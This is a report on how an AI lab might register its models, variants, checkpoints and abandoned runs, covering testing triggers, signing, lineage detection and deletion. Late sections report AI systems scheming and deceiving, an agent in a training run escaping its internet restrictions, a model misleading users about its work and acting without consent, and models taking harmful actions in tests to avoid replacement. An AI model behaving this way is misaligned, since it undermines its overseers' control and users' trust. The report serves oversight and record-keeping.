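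A list built on this approach would record uses of AI more than models. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to inventory their existing and proposed uses of AI, including AI inside other companies' products, and to note what data and systems each one can reach. It also recommends an approval step for material changes. A list of uses suits a bank, which rents most of its AI and cannot see the weights. A lab also has the weights, and a list of uses would leave out any weights that nobody is running.

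### What sets off a new assessment at a lab

Anthropic and Google DeepMind at first set numerical triggers. Under earlier versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the company ran a quick preliminary assessment of a model, then a comprehensive one if the model was notably more capable than the last one assessed comprehensively. A model counted as notably more capable if its scores on automated tests in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at other times.

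Effective compute measures progress by a model's performance, not by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. If a new model does as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold, however the lab achieved it. Alder's main model was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A successor that performed like a scaled-up version trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would meet the trigger, even if most of the gain came from better methods and Alder had used far less compute.

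Each new version was compared with the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, not with the previous version, so small improvements added up. Suppose Alder makes three updates, each worth a factor of 1.6 in effective compute. Each is well below the threshold of four, but 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1, so the third update would trigger a comprehensive assessment. A lab that compared each version only with the one before could keep releasing small updates indefinitely without reaching the threshold.

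Anthropic based its other trigger on elapsed time because it could not precisely measure how much fine-tuning and better prompting add to a model's capabilities. A model could therefore need a new test even if its weights had not changed, since testers might have learned in the meantime how to get more out of it.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Compared with Anthropic's policy, it was looser on compute but stricter on time. The September 2025 framework relies on judgement instead. After a new model's first release, the company does another assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

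Anthropic moved to scheduled reporting when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The central document is now a Risk Report, which covers the risks from its models together and which the company committed to publish every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model affects the last report's analysis. The arrangement has lasted through several revisions, and version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, still has sections on the scope and timing of the reports and on outside review.

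With a regular report, the lab doesn't have to argue over whether each new variant has crossed a threshold. But the list of models becomes more important. Under the old triggers, staff started from a particular model and asked whether it needed testing. To report on the company's models as a group, they first have to know which models it includes.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to the banks' old rule. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what the company's systems can do, including significant ones that only staff use. It also covers major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates and distilled models are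 covered only if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. The FRONTIER Act bill uses some of the same examples to define a substantial modification.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out when a company may rely on old results for a new model. The new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment if it meets three conditions. First, it must not create any materially different way for a serious risk to come about. Second, its scores on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk must be no higher than the reference model's, allowing for a negligible margin of error. Third, the company must not know of any difference in design, abilities, tendencies or access to tools that could foreseeably make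 the risk materially worse.

A company makes this judgement separately for each systemic risk. If a model qualifies for one risk, it does not need the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for on that risk. Alder could therefore show that an update is covered for biological weapons but still have to commission new tests for cyberattacks. A single "tested: yes or no" field could not record this, so the registry would need a field for each risk, naming the model whose results Alder is relying on.

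Outsiders can check numerical triggers more easily than terms such as "material" or "significant", but the triggers are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. The broader terms can cover changes that no formula anticipated, such as a new tool. However, they let the company decide whether a change is important, and it would save time and money by deciding that it isn't. The banks' guidance addressed this partly by having people outside the development team review the work, and a lab could do the same with staff who did not build the model.

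### The ten artifacts under the testing rule

The table shows which existing results Alder could still rely on for each artifact. It assumes Alder has fully tested the public assistant and nothing else, except where it mentions other results.

| Artifact | Which results still cover it? | Own entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 60% through pretraining | The base model's, once Alder has them, if the checkpoint is no more capable | No |
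| Base model | None for refusals, since it never had safety training | Yes |
| Public assistant | Its own | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | None for refusals | Yes |
| Alder 4 Trusted | The assistant's results for ability, but not for safeguards | Yes |
| Quantised copy | The assistant's, if a quick comparison finds no real difference | Probably not |
| Alder Mini | None directly; the assistant could serve as a reference model | Yes |
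| Team fine-tune | Depends on whether the extra training changed its refusals or abilities | Depends |
| Research agent | None; it has newer post-training and tools | Yes |
| Abandoned successor | None | Yes |

Alder would end up with seven entries, or eight if the team fine-tune needs its own tests. That is manageable, and the rule gives separate entries to the artifacts that most need them, the helpful-only version and the research agent. Cross-references, as in the banks' rule, would link the entries for the model family.

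The numerical triggers work less well for the abandoned successor. Alder stopped that run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only twice the compute of its main model. Unless better methods had contributed another factor of two, the successor would have fallen short of Anthropic's old fourfold threshold, and a lab that registered only models that met the trigger would have omitted its largest set of weights. A lab that copied the 2011 inventory could omit it too. The successor was under development until Alder abandoned it, but it never went into use, so staff could argue that it had never "retired".

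### Somebody has to know that the variant exists

To decide whether old test results cover a new version, staff need to know that it exists, what changed and who has it. Alder's team fine-tune is the variant most likely to be missed. An engineer could make it in an afternoon, and colleagues might regard it as the public assistant with a few improvements. Nobody would ask whether the old refusal tests still applied, because nobody outside the team would know about the extra training.

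Under the 2011 guidance, model owners at banks were responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models. This is sensible because owners know what they have changed, but they also have the most to lose from the extra work. An owner who reports a change may have to wait for a validation before using the model, and might avoid that wait by calling the change a minor adjustment.

The labs' rules are also somewhat circular. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly, which OpenAI can learn only by measuring them. The quick tests in Anthropic's old policy and in the EU code reduce the problem, because a lab can run them on many more variants than it could assess in full. But someone still has to choose which variants get the quick tests.

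A lab can answer much of this objection by registering a variant before anyone tests it. The banks' inventory already worked this way to some extent. It included models under development, which might not yet have been validated, and had room for planned validation dates and policy exceptions. Similarly, under SR 26-2, a bank first identifies the models it considers immaterial and may never examine them closely. SR 26-2 also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until then.

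At Alder, the team fine-tune could get an entry on the day the engineer saves the weights. The entry would name the parent model and the person responsible, and list the test status as "not yet assessed". Evaluators could later attach new results, or link to the public assistant's results and explain why they think these still apply. If an entry no longer required a full validation, teams would have less reason to hide a model or to describe a new one as an old one with small changes. Alder could also restrict what staff do with an untested model, so that the status has some practical effect.

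Early registration needs its own trigger, though, because the testing rule cannot provide one. A rule to "register every new model" would again raise the question of what counts as new. Alder would need to tie registration to an event its computers can detect, such as saving weights outside a training job or loading them onto chips to answer requests. The end of a training run would be a poor trigger, because a merge like the K2 Team's happens without a training run.

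## How can a lab prove that two sets of weights are the same or related?

Alder's entry for the team fine-tune would name the public assistant as its parent, but at first the only evidence would be the engineer's own statement. A lab can use a short calculation to prove that two files are identical. To show that one model descends from another, it needs either a trustworthy record from the training job or a statistical test on the finished models, which can give the wrong answer.

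### Proving that two files are identical

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If the weights on Alder's servers have the same hash as the weights its evaluators tested, they are the same weights.

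A large model usually takes up many files. Besides the weights, which developers split into pieces, there is a configuration file and a tokenizer, the table for cutting text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for treating them all as one unit, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works in four steps:

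1. Software computes the hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash.
3. The lab signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the lab holds.
4. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the manifest, then hash the files again and compare the results with the list.

If the signature on the manifest of file hashes fails to verify, somebody has altered the manifest or signed it with another key. If one file's hash doesn't match, that file has changed. The signature is in a separate file, so the lab doesn't have to repackage the model. Google (2023) recommended signing models straight after training so that users could be sure they had exactly what the trainer uploaded. NVIDIA now signs model versions in the OpenSSF format.

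A lab can also log its signatures. Sigstore, a free signing service, records each one in a log that allows additions but no deletions, and PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for unexpected signatures. A lab would not want its unreleased models in a public log, but the OpenSSF standard also works with a private copy of Sigstore.

Alder should compare the hashes of the weights files as well as the manifests. The public assistant and Alder 4 Trusted have the same weights, but their manifests would differ if their configuration files did. Customers can't make this comparison because they reach Alder's models through its servers and never receive a file to hash, so they would have to take Alder's word that two products share their weights.

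### What a hash cannot show

A hypothetical model could have a single weight, which the developer stores as one character in a text file. Anyone can reproduce the hash of such a file on an ordinary computer.

| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 1, then a line break | 4355a46b |

Changing the weight from 1 to 2 gives a completely different hash. So does a line break added to the end of the file by a text editor, although the weight is still 1. Cryptographers design hash functions this way so that nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. As a result, the distance between two hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. After one more training step, the hash of Alder's base model would be as different from the old one as the hash of another company's model.

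Staff often split a weight file into different pieces or convert it to another format, and each change alters the hash, as the added line break did. Alder could reduce the problem by loading the weights, putting them in an agreed order and format, and hashing the numbers instead of the file. A re-saved copy would then match the original, but the quantised copy still would not, because its numbers are different.

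Matching hashes prove that two models are the same, but different hashes don't prove that they are unrelated, or even that they behave differently. A registry that used the hash as a model's only identifier would gain a new model every time someone converted a file. A better registry gives each entry a permanent identifier and lists all the known hashes under it.

### Signed records of training

A lab can have its training system sign a record of each run, just as software companies often have their build systems sign a record of which source files went into a program. The record would contain the hashes of the starting weights, the training data, and the resulting weights, along with the version of the code.

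Suppose Alder's base model has hash A, the public assistant has hash B and the team fine-tune has hash C. One signed record documents the job that turned A into B, and another documents the job that turned B into C. Anyone with the public key can follow the chain from C back to A, and an engineer without the private key can't replace a record unnoticed. A merged model like the K2 Team's would need a record with five inputs.

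The OpenSSF format did not fully support this when it came out in June 2025. It had an optional section for extra fields, but support for that section was still to come. Maruseac and colleagues said the group was working on adding training data sources, model version and hardware. A 2025 talk at SciPy, a scientific computing conference, described putting datasets and other files in the same manifest as the model.

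Even a complete set of records can include false ones. A signature shows only that whoever held the key vouched for the record, so a staff member with access to the key could sign a false one. A more likely problem is that an engineer copies the public assistant to another machine and trains it there without making a record. Alder would then have to work out the new model's origin from the model itself.

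### Family resemblance in the weights

Before pretraining, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, and traces of those starting values survive a surprising amount of later training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from the same random numbers.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small components inside each layer. The order is arbitrary, but ordinary training does not shuffle it. Unit 12 of a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 12 of its parent, whereas in an unrelated model the closest match to unit 12 could be anywhere. Software pairs up the units of the two models by similarity and measures how well the pairing preserves the order, using the Spearman rank correlation:

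r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the gap between a unit's position and its partner's. With five units that each pair with the unit in the same position, r is 1. If the first two swap partners, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, Σd² is 26 and r is −0.3, which is what an unrelated model might give. The software converts r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models had started separately.

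Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the models, Llemma, was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. That much extra training would probably exceed the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models, but the test still linked Llemma to Llama 2.

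Someone could hide a model's origin from this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version that lines up the units first. Its output behaves like a p-value but has no mathematical guarantee. It was near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, while 141 unrelated pairs taken together showed no sign of being related. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

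Neither version can detect distillation, because a distilled copy such as Alder Mini starts from its own random numbers.

Weights can also help a lab reconstruct a whole family of models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines a model tree, in which each fine-tuned model has one parent, and tries to recover it from the weights alone. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) found every parent–child link in an experiment with 25 small trees, using only the distance between sets of weights. Distance does not show which model came first, but a lab can usually tell from the file dates.

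Simple distance works only if the models have the same shape, and some related models don't. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers took the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. Heavy fine-tuning can also defeat older methods. In *SELF* (2025), two earlier weight-based tests missed some heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the similarity scores of two such tests fell after extensive fine-tuning. Both papers propose methods that did better. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does too, by comparing how models shift their attention when a prompt changes slightly. It scored related models above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. In all three papers, the developers tested their own methods, so independent results could well be less clear.

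### Testing a model from its answers

Sometimes the tester can't see the weights and has to compare the models' answers instead. For example, Alder might suspect that another company's chatbot runs on a stolen copy of its model, or an internal team might offer colleagues a service without saying which model it uses.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short random prompts to a model and its suspected parent and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so they measure the model's agreement with control models known not to be its parent. They then use a z-test to check whether the suspected parent agrees with the model more often than every control does.

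Suppose Alder sends 1,000 prompts to a mystery model, and the model matches the public assistant on 620 and the closest control on 480. The z-score is about 6.3, far too high to be chance. If the model had matched the assistant on only 500, the z-score would be about 0.9, and Alder would have no grounds to claim a link.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on over 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. Using more prompts found more pairs but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that extensive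 fine-tuning can hide the parent.

A newer method checks whether two models make the same unusual mistakes, which are more distinctive than shared right answers because many capable models answer correctly. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) pick 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They ask the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and count how many of the 160 answers match the original's.

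The Stemma paper tested its method on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. At a setting that allowed false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs (about 7), Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs and missed about 12. The paper's rerun of the method from Nikolić and colleagues caught 19.4% at the same setting.

Much of that gap seems to come from the format of the prompts. Many of the comparisons gave the original model plain text and the suspect chat-formatted text, which made the older methods less accurate. When both received plain text, the method from Nikolić and colleagues ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, although Stemma still caught more related pairs at the 1% setting (89.8%, against 81.6% for the best older method). A lab should therefore measure error rates on its own models and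 set-up before relying on a published figure. Alder's main model has about 35 times as many weights as the largest that Stemma's developers tested.

Testing a model against more registry entries produces more false alarms. If Alder compared an unidentified model with 300 unrelated entries, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly identify about three of them as parents. At most one of the model's matches could be its direct parent. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for a claim. Alder could use the test to shorten the list of candidates and then compare weights or search the training records.

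Ogawa and colleagues went further and tried to rebuild whole family trees of models without seeing their weights. Their method needs the probability that each model assigns to a given text, which some services provide. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. A model should therefore assign higher probability than its parent to examples from one task, and about the same probability to examples from the others. Compared with its grandparent, it should assign higher probability to examples from two tasks.

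The main version of the method subtracts the second-largest rise, or the size of the largest fall if that is bigger, from the largest rise. If the changes for three tasks are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.05, the score is 0.7, which suggests a parent. If they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the score is only 0.2. Software then picks the tree with the highest total score. Across the 25 trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the tester had the original training examples, and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing that every model descended directly from the base would have been right 32% of the time. The experiments assumed that no model was missing from the set and left out merges, so results on a real lab's collection would probably be worse.

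Distillation needs a different approach. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the student with an earlier version of itself. It measures the surprisal of answers from several possible teachers under both versions, where a higher surprisal means the model gives the answer a lower probability. If the average surprisal of teacher A's answers is 1.5 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, and that of teacher B's answers is 1.4 and 1.1, then A is the more likely teacher because its answers had the larger drop (0.6 compared with 0.3).

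Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the student's earlier version as a reference, the same measure was right 29% of the time for students of one teacher and never for students of the other two. The experiments covered only students with a single teacher in their last stage of training. If Alder Mini learned from the assistant from the start, the method would be hard to apply because there would be no version from before that training to compare against. Alder's training records, if someone kept them, would still show what Mini was trained on.

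### What a registry entry should record

These tests can help check records or fill gaps in them, but recording the parent when the weights are first saved takes much less work. The table shows what Alder might enter for the team fine-tune and what the EU asks for about a model on the market. The EU column comes from the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's code of practice.

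| Field | Alder's entry for the team fine-tune | Nearest field on the EU form |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent code that stays the same if staff re-save the file | A unique model name and the names of its public versions |
| Hash | One for the weights in an agreed format, and one for each saved file | Evidence of authenticity "where available": for example, a hash if the company distributes files, or a web address for a service |
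| Parent | Identifier and hash of the public assistant; relationship: fine-tuned | Names and versions of any models it modifies, if they were already on the market |
| Training data | Hash and location of the collection of Alder's code | Types of data, how the company obtained, selected and cleaned them, and how much it used |
| Compute | Operations in this job, and the running total including the parent | Training compute, to two significant figures for the Commission's AI Office |
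| Owner | The engineer and the team | The company's legal name |
| Date | When the job saved the weights | First release, and first day on the EU market |
| Status | In internal use; not yet assessed | None |

The parent field has to hold more than one model, because a merged model has several parents. It should also state how each parent is related to the model. For a distilled copy, the teacher should be listed with the training data as well. Alder needs the running total of compute for the legal thresholds.

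The EU form covers training data and energy use in more detail than most registries would need, but its fields for identity and lineage are much less detailed. A company that only sells access through its servers can give a web address as evidence of authenticity, but the address does not show which weights are behind it. The dependencies field covers only models "previously placed on the market", and a company with none writes "N/A". That would be the correct answer for Alder, which built its public assistant from a base model it never released. On the same reading, Anthropic's "Not applicable" in a field with the same name on its public summary for Claude Opus 5 is not evidence that the model had no unreleased ancestors.

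This suits the form's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company must have the documentation ready when it puts a model on the market and keep old versions of it for ten years afterwards. It must also protect the records from unintended alterations, which Alder could do by signing them the way it signs its weights. But the form lists only public versions, so Alder's helpful-only version and research agent would not appear on it by name, and the abandoned successor would have no form.

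## Should checkpoints and abandoned training runs be recorded?

Alder's abandoned successor would have no EU form, and neither would the checkpoints Alder saved while training its public assistant. The internal registry has to account for both. A separate entry for every checkpoint would make the few that matter hard to find, but an abandoned run can produce stronger weights than any model the lab sells. The most workable rule is to open an entry for each large run when it starts, have software log the saved files under it, and give a checkpoint its own entry once someone uses it.

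### Why labs save so many

Training a large model uses tens of thousands of chips at once, and hardware failures regularly interrupt it. The lab then reloads its last checkpoint and repeats the training done since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On those figures, each lost hour cost between $60,000 and $300,000. Labs also use checkpoints to rewind training, as the K2 Team did, and to test the model as it develops.

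Resuming a run exactly where it stopped takes more than the weights. At each step, the training software calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, typically keeps two running averages for each one: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. A simplified version of its rule is:

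new weight = old weight − s × m / √v

An optimiser such as Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradients and v of their squares, and moves the weight by about s × m / √v, where s is the step size. If a weight's gradients keep the same sign and size, m / √v is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by nearly a full step. If they keep changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves. A run resumed without m and v would have to rebuild both averages, and its steps would be poorly sized for a while. A full save therefore includes them, along with the step number and the run's place in the training data.

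Suppose a lab trains a model with one trillion weights for 90 days and saves it every hour. That makes 90 × 24 = 2,160 checkpoints. The table assumes two bytes for each weight and four for each of the optimiser's averages.

| Part of the save | Size of one save | All 2,160 saves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 4,320 terabytes |
| Optimiser state | 8 terabytes | 17,280 terabytes |
| Step number, place in the data and so on | Negligible | Negligible |
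| Total | 10 terabytes | 21,600 terabytes |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping everything would cost $432,000 a month. That is little compared with the cost of the run, since even Epoch AI's lowest figures for GPT-4.5 imply a cost of about $130 million. Labs may still delete checkpoints, as the K2 Team did, because fast storage close to the chips is limited.

After the run, a lab can shrink each checkpoint by 80% by discarding the optimiser state. The remaining 2 terabytes are still a working model. Anyone who has them can run or fine-tune the model, or resume pretraining with a fresh optimiser after some initial instability.

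The Pythia models are an older case with unusually full records. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released them in 2023 so that researchers could study how language models change during training. The 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each has 154 checkpoints. For each model, EleutherAI saved one checkpoint before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. It published the 2,464 checkpoints as numbered revisions of the 16 named models, so a reader sees a short list of models and can open any of them to find its checkpoints.

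### What a part-trained model can do

Alder's checkpoint from 60% of the way through pretraining had used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024. If Alder trained at a steady rate for 90 days, the run would have passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on day 6, and 2,016 of the 2,160 hourly checkpoints would have come after that.

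Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Labs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining tends to be weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute. The checkpoint has also had no post-training, though that can take relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

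The loss, also called log-perplexity, is a better guide. It is the model's average surprisal at the next token of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. Raising e (about 2.718) to the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then below 2.23.

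Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large jumps in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and the models below 0.8 had what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods, such as reinforcement learning and prompting, mostly draw them out. If he is right, a raw checkpoint may have abilities that nobody has yet observed in it.

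Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab that tracked only loss would see no difference between two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, even if one had gone through months of reinforcement learning.

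The measure still works well for pretraining checkpoints, because software can calculate it for each one without anyone designing a new test. Alder could flag the first checkpoint in any run whose loss falls below that of the best base model it has fully tested. Suppose Alder 4's base model finished at 0.80 and its successor reached that loss on day 50. Every later checkpoint would probably be a stronger starting point than anything Alder had assessed, even though the successor's compute was too small to meet Anthropic's old fourfold trigger. Alder would have to measure both runs on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

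Recent progress makes this check more useful. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted a trend to the 13 base models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about six months at the newer rate, compared with more than three and a half years at the older one. The newer rate is based on less than a year of data and only some of the 13 models, so it could easily change. If it holds, a half-finished run is more likely to have overtaken the lab's best product.

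Labs test unfinished models, and the results can be worse than those for the finished model. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against deploying an early snapshot, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had not yet corrected that snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions. Its 2026 card for Fable 5.1 mostly gives results from the final snapshots. A registry with one set of results for Claude Opus 4 would have to omit Apollo's warning or attach it to weights that Apollo had not tested.

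Unfinished models can also act outside the lab. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training on its most powerful models after an agent in a training run found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot (Digital Trends, *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*). Training has since resumed without internet access for the models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). To investigate an incident like this, a lab has to know which checkpoint the agent was running on.

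Two proposals for slowing AI development would also depend on records made during training. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki wants each lab to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A model could cross such a limit in the middle of a run. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. If the 14 days begin when training ends, staff could start using a nearly finished checkpoint earlier, unless the company counts the checkpoint as a new model too.

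### How much computing goes into unreleased work

AI companies spend most of their model development money on things other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, counting pretraining and post-training as part of a final run.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs of released models |
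|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion in 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million in the year to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million in the year to June 2025 | 12.3% |

Besides training the models they released, AI companies paid for small experiments, trial runs to reduce the risk of a large training run, synthetic training data, and models they trained but never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how the money was divided among these. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on them, and a registry that listed only released models would omit all of this work.

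The OpenAI figure depends on a guess about how many years its research cost was spread over. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the cost wasn't spread, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12%. If it was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%. The conclusion holds in each case. MiniMax's figure is less certain, because its video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

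Spending also overstates how much computation the unreleased work used. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than a final run does, because jobs fail and staff stop to debug them. Suppose $1 million buys 500,000 hours on chips that can each perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over those hours, the chips would perform about 5.3 × 10²³ operations at 30% of full speed and 1.8 × 10²³ at 10%. Denain and Wu therefore warn against reading their percentages as shares of FLOP.

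OpenAI's budget has grown since, and Epoch AI put its projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Anthropic's IPO filing gives more recent but less detailed figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. That amount includes staff using Claude for their own work, so it doesn't show how much went into models that Anthropic never released. An auditor would need internal records to split it further.

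### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had fallen short of safety standards. In internal tests, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also occasionally continued a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools when this could be risky.

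OpenAI cancelled the product, but Digital Trends reports that the company hopes to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models and is investigating what caused the problems. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. Bloomberg does not report whether the new model uses the same base.

A list of products would go straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A useful registry would also have an entry for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, with its test results and the reason for the cancellation, and a linked entry for its base model. The link is important because the model's tendency to mislead users could have come from the base model or from later training. If later training caused it, a new model built from the same base could be free of the fault. If the base model contributed, every descendant could inherit the tendency,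 so the staff who build the next one should see a warning when they open the base model's entry.

The case also shows why "abandoned" is too vague a status. GPT-6.1 Astra already had a name and a planned launch month, while Alder's successor stopped partway through pretraining. The training that OpenAI paused in September later resumed, so it was never abandoned. A registry could record whether a run is active, paused, finished or abandoned, and separately whether the lab has released anything from it.

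### Keeping and deleting weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones, and that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional tests to avoid being replaced. More speculatively, it thought the models might have interests that matter morally. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript with the weights.

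Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The label "retired" doesn't show whether a model's weights still exist. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines it to mean only that requests to the model fail, and the definition covers only the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there. A registry needs one field for where people can use a model and another for whether the lab still has the weights.

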